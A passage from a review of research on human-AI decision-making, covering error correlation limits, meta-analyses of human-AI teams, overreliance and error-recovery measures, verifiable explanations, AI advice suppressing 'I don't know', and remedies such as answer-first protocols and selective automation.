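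The person and the model also need different strengths if they are to do better together than either does alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a 2022 proof by Donahue and colleagues, who summarise a team's performance by error rates on different types of case. The team can't beat its better member if one member is at least as good as the other on every type, or if each member's error rate is the same across all types.

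Even when a gain is possible, the physician may not know how to get it. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn several calibrated probabilities into one yes/no answer, such as averaging them or following the most confident predictor. Unless a rule almost always follows the same predictor, it will do worse than the least accurate predictor in some situations. The only safe exception to following the same predictor is to defer to another who is completely certain. They conclude that a guarantee requires either independent predictions or data on how the predictions and outcomes occur together.

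Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone who knows only that an AI is at least somewhat informative can be sure of gaining from it. She can be sure if the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from her own. If they tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure only if the AI is informative enough and her own judgment is weak enough to make up for the shared errors. The correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 models was 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on forecasts of social science experiments. Prompting for contrarian reasoning lowered these figures to 0.50 and −0.34, but it was the only prompt that made a correlation negative, and the resulting gain was small.

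*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a limit on the correlation between a human's errors and an AI's. Above that limit, no rule based on their answers and confidence can outperform the better of the two. In image recognition data, pairs below the limit gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it showed no significant gain. The exact formula holds only when both the human and the AI are barely better than chance. The limit also doesn't apply when discussion produces a new answer, as might happen when a physician rereads a radiograph after an explanation.

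### Uses beyond a single decision

One objection is that explanations also help people contest decisions, hold organisations accountable and learn. The payoffs for one biopsy do not include these benefits.

Guo and colleagues reply that their method covers any use in which someone is uncertain about the true state of something. Contesting a loan refusal is one such use, because the applicant may not know whether the lender had the right figure for her debts. An explanation that doesn't change the loan officer's decision could still be very valuable to the applicant when she decides whether to appeal.

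The researchers treat an audit the same way. In their test, the auditor had to decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, using descriptions of up to five features inside the model. For an ideal auditor, the benefit stopped growing after three features. A language model acting as the auditor gained only 4 percentage points of accuracy from five, well short of the ideal. An evaluator can also calculate an explanation's potential under many payoffs and report the lowest result when the payoffs are unclear, for example because doctors consider a missed diagnosis worse in younger patients.

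Learning requires a series of decisions. Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model an algorithm that chooses which features a person considers. It can choose features she already understands, or more informative ones that she will misjudge until she learns how important they are. The more weight the algorithm gives to future decisions, the more it favours the informative features. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) applies a similar model to medical tests. An explanation that makes the current decision slightly worse can therefore be worth giving if it improves enough later decisions.

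The reply is convincing for appeals, audits and learning, but less so for accountability. A lender that has to explain its refusals may build a fairer model, and applicants would benefit even if none of them read the explanations. An evaluator could count this benefit only by treating the lender's choice of model as another decision. Some people also believe that a refused applicant is owed a reason whether or not she can use it. That is a claim about how organisations should treat people, and resolving uncertainty about the facts would not settle it.

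## What people do with explanations

An explanation that would greatly help an ideal decision-maker may do little to help a real one. To measure how much explanations help real people, researchers usually give them a question, a model's answer and sometimes an explanation, then mark each person's final answer right or wrong.

### Measuring reliance

Reliance is appropriate when people follow a model where it is right and override it where it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure overreliance as the share of a model's wrong answers that people accept. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measure error recovery, the share of wrong answers that people replace with the right one. When a question has more than two possible answers,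 someone can reject a wrong answer and still get the question wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 40 of 100 questions, and a person accepts 20 of those answers, replaces 12 with the right answer and replaces 8 with another wrong one. Her overreliance is 50% and her error recovery is 30%. Her accuracy depends on the second figure:

accuracy = share the model gets right × agreement with right answers + share it gets wrong × error recovery

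If she agrees with 90% of the model's right answers, her accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%.

Researchers disagree about which cases count as overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies. Ten count any wrong final answer that matches the model's, even if the person had chosen it before seeing the advice. Another ten leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, so they must have people answer once before seeing the advice.

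Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, agree with Guo and colleagues that following a wrong answer is not always a mistake. They would instead ask whether the person followed the judgment that was more likely to be right.

People with the same reliance score can also perform very differently. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model is right only 10% of the time, but two people can always tell when it is right. Alone, one solves 80% of the problems and the other 50%. Both rely on the model perfectly, but with its help they solve 82% and 55%.

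Many studies ask people how much they trust the model, which is easier than recording reliance. But a person who trusts a model may follow its wrong answers as readily as its right ones. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the system more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43) and the evidence documents less often (−0.29). The trust rating reflected how much people followed the system, not how well they chose when to follow it. The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and verdict use within each of its three groups, which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation because the groups did not differ significantly in trust or verdict use.

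### What the pooled experiments show

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of many experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers generative AI. Its AI agents find the papers, extract the results and update the analysis as new studies appear. This table compares the 2024 results with the *AutoAnalysis* results as of 26 October 2026.

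| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI help did better than about 70% of people without it. The negative figures mean that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The −0.35 figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the newer experiments did not test the AI alone.

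The averages hide opposite results. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), and better than people alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46). One team used the same experimental design for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

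A 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference, and suggested that researchers pay less attention to both. The 2026 analysis found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Explanations from generative models may be more useful because these models can write out an argument, whereas earlier systems mostly highlighted important features. But the 2026 finding is exploratory, and experiments that include explanations may differ from the others in their tasks or participants.

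People with a model can also do better than people alone because they follow the model more often, whatever the explanation contains. Early studies credited explanations with improving people's decisions, but the models in them were much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people defer to the model would have helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. On beer reviews, people judged 82% correctly alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when an explanation was added. On two of the three tasks, explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong. The 2026 analysis links explanations only to gains over people alone, so extra deference to stronger models could account for the link.

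### Visual puzzles and law-school logic

Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments that separate the effect of a model's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first two, people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the model's answer, and then an explanation. They could revise their own answer at each step. The explanation was either a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a network built for such puzzles.

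| | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the model's answer improved students' accuracy without making them more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, and it didn't help them spot the model's errors. In an analysis of 206 responses, students were right 33.7% of the time when the model was wrong, both before and after the explanation. When the model was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a modest benefit.

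The second experiment had 100 students in five groups. Each student tried ten hard puzzles, and the model was right on six of them. Students without help got 24.6% right. The groups that saw the model's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities for the eight options made no significant difference.

Error recovery was 16.2% with written explanations (13 of 80 wrong answers) and 37.5% with probabilities (30 of 80), with 20 students in each group and four wrong answers per student. The difference across the four kinds of help was not quite significant (p = 0.055). The comparison is also flawed because Claude wrote the explanations but the probabilities came from the specialised network, and the researchers chose each group's puzzles separately to get six right answers and four wrong ones. Some of the network's mistakes may have been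 easier to notice.

The third experiment gave 80 students ten logic questions of the kind used in the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The answers came from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right.

| What students saw with the model's answer | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
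| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations raised both agreement and recovery. The group that received them was the only one more accurate than the model itself, which scored 60%, and it was significantly more accurate than every other group. The evidence on recovery is less clear, because the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, and one of them is probably a mistake. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although accuracy differed by up to 25 percentage points.

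The instructions to ChatGPT-5 may explain much of this success. Cohen and colleagues asked it for a sentence or two about each of the four options, including how the option related to the argument. When the model chose wrongly, a student could still read its comment on the right answer. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, where one of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, and a well-written argument for a wrong answer is unlikely to help anyone reject it. The experiment doesn't show that language models explain logic better than experts, or that explaining only the chosen answer would have worked as well.

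### Whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. Their main example is a maze. If a model's answer is only that there is a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check it. If the model also draws the path, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. By this argument, a path that is easy to check helps with a single decision even if it doesn't show how the model really found its answer.

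The kind of check has to fit the question. A path that crosses a wall shows the explanation is wrong, but there could still be another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them proves little. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each one.

A list of important features rarely allows this kind of check. The model may give a believable reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. Even a person who spots a bad reason still has to solve the problem.

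Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people and AI together outperformed either alone even without explanations. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed checking, which may have influenced their sorting.

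Cohen and colleagues' experiments provide a newer test of the thesis. Comments on all four options in a logic question resemble paths to all three exits, since the reader can compare each comment with the text. A written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to use because the reader has to match the words to the shapes. The results therefore fit the thesis, but the opposite results might have fit it too. A rule such as "each row has one more triangle" is easy to check by counting, so a supporter could have explained success with the puzzles that way. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how hard the explanations were to check, and the two tasks used different models.

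Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study gives better support. People used far fewer wrong verdicts than right ones, whichever explanation they saw, probably because they could check the evidence documents. They named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, and some checked the explanations against the documents to find mistakes. But every group had the documents, and the study measured only whether people used a verdict or chose to do more research, so they could reject a wrong verdict without finding the right one.

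For many important decisions, people can't fully check the model's answer. Fok and Weld accept that checking is less useful when the outcome depends partly on chance, as with reoffending. In the biopsy example, the physician can check whether the radiograph shows a shadow and whether the patient has had surgery there, but only the biopsy can show whether the shadow is cancer. An explanation could still reveal a serious fault, such as by highlighting something outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such obvious signs are rare. If they are right, explanations will help least with the medical and legal predictions that people have often most wanted explained.

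### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

When people have no way of checking an answer, it may be best not to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get a short answer from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that the model almost always got wrong.

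In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the later experiments, when nothing was at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of all the questions right, and people with it got 9.2%. So besides leading people to guess more, the AI must have led some to give up answers they would have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

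Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so guessing was worthwhile only if the guess was more than 50% likely to be right. This table shows the results of the fourth of the five studies, which reminded people of the payments before every question. The last column is calculated from the other two.

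| With money at stake | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| With AI | 8% | 16% | 76% |

On average, people without the AI lost about half a cent per question and people with it lost about 6 cents. Without money at stake, people with the AI had declined only 2% of the questions and got 11% right. The payments also led them to ask for advice on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. In the final study, the advice appeared whether people wanted it or not, and the results were similar.

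Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to believe one about a film. Following the advice might have been appropriate by Fok and Weld's standard. The experiments show how much harm a wrong answer can do when people have no warning, but they don't show that people would give up their own judgment as readily for a model they knew to be unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that they didn't test advice that is usually right. The newer models they tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

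### Remedies and what they cost

One way to reduce overreliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work on this and similar methods, such as making people wait for the model's advice. In that work, people accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, and they performed best with the methods they liked and trusted least.

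Deciding before seeing a model's advice doesn't by itself prevent overreliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer two LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars, then revise their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw ordinary advice, while others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or an argument that left them to work out the answer. The table covers the LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the model's.

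| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 37% |

Every participant answered first, but when the model was wrong, they still switched to its answer more than half the time. The experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without answering first. The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, though not for the jars. It may also lose its effect once people have seen it many times.

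Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the answer made people follow wrong advice less often. They may also have followed right advice less often, but that drop could be due to chance. If the figures hold and the model is right in nine out of ten disagreements, highlighting would lower the share of good choices from 64% to 53%. Leaving out the answer also slowed people down. On the jars, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people given ordinary advice. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen well, so they were unlikely to notice their mistakes.

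Another remedy is to make the model's answers easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the model's answer when checking isn't worth it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time. For some mazes it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

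In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no notable difference to overreliance. In the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because following the path was much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more. A highlighted path, for example, is easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for right answers, much as payments made people more careful in Marcoccia and colleagues' studies.

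Every wrong path in these studies contained a visible mistake, but wrong paths from real models rarely do. It is more practical to put the evidence beside the answer. Warren and colleagues report that people in earlier studies opened only 10% to 28% of linked sources, whereas 64% of their own participants opened both documents for every claim. Their participants could read the documents in the same window, without leaving the task. Someone still has to find relevant, reliable evidence, and the reader needs time to go through it.

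The last remedy is to take people out of some decisions. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the model's answer had been final on every visual puzzle where its top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next. On the other puzzles, they kept the answers of the students who had seen the probabilities. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. Among the group's 200 responses, 23 wrong answers where students had rejected good advice would have become right, and 5 right answers where they had corrected the model would have become wrong.

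The researchers set the 10-point threshold before they looked at the students' performance, but the calculation covers only ten puzzles, so one unusual puzzle could change it a lot. The pooled evidence gives the idea some support. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better relative to the stronger of the two working alone when they divided the work, although that finding is exploratory too. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few for a clear result.

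The drawback is that nobody checks the model's confident mistakes. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so a similar rule would have accepted many of them without review. Before letting the model decide such cases alone, a hospital or lender would need to know how often it is wrong when it is confident, and for which groups. Where a person must make the final decision, Cohen and colleagues suggest using the same gap in probabilities to show which answers need a closer look.
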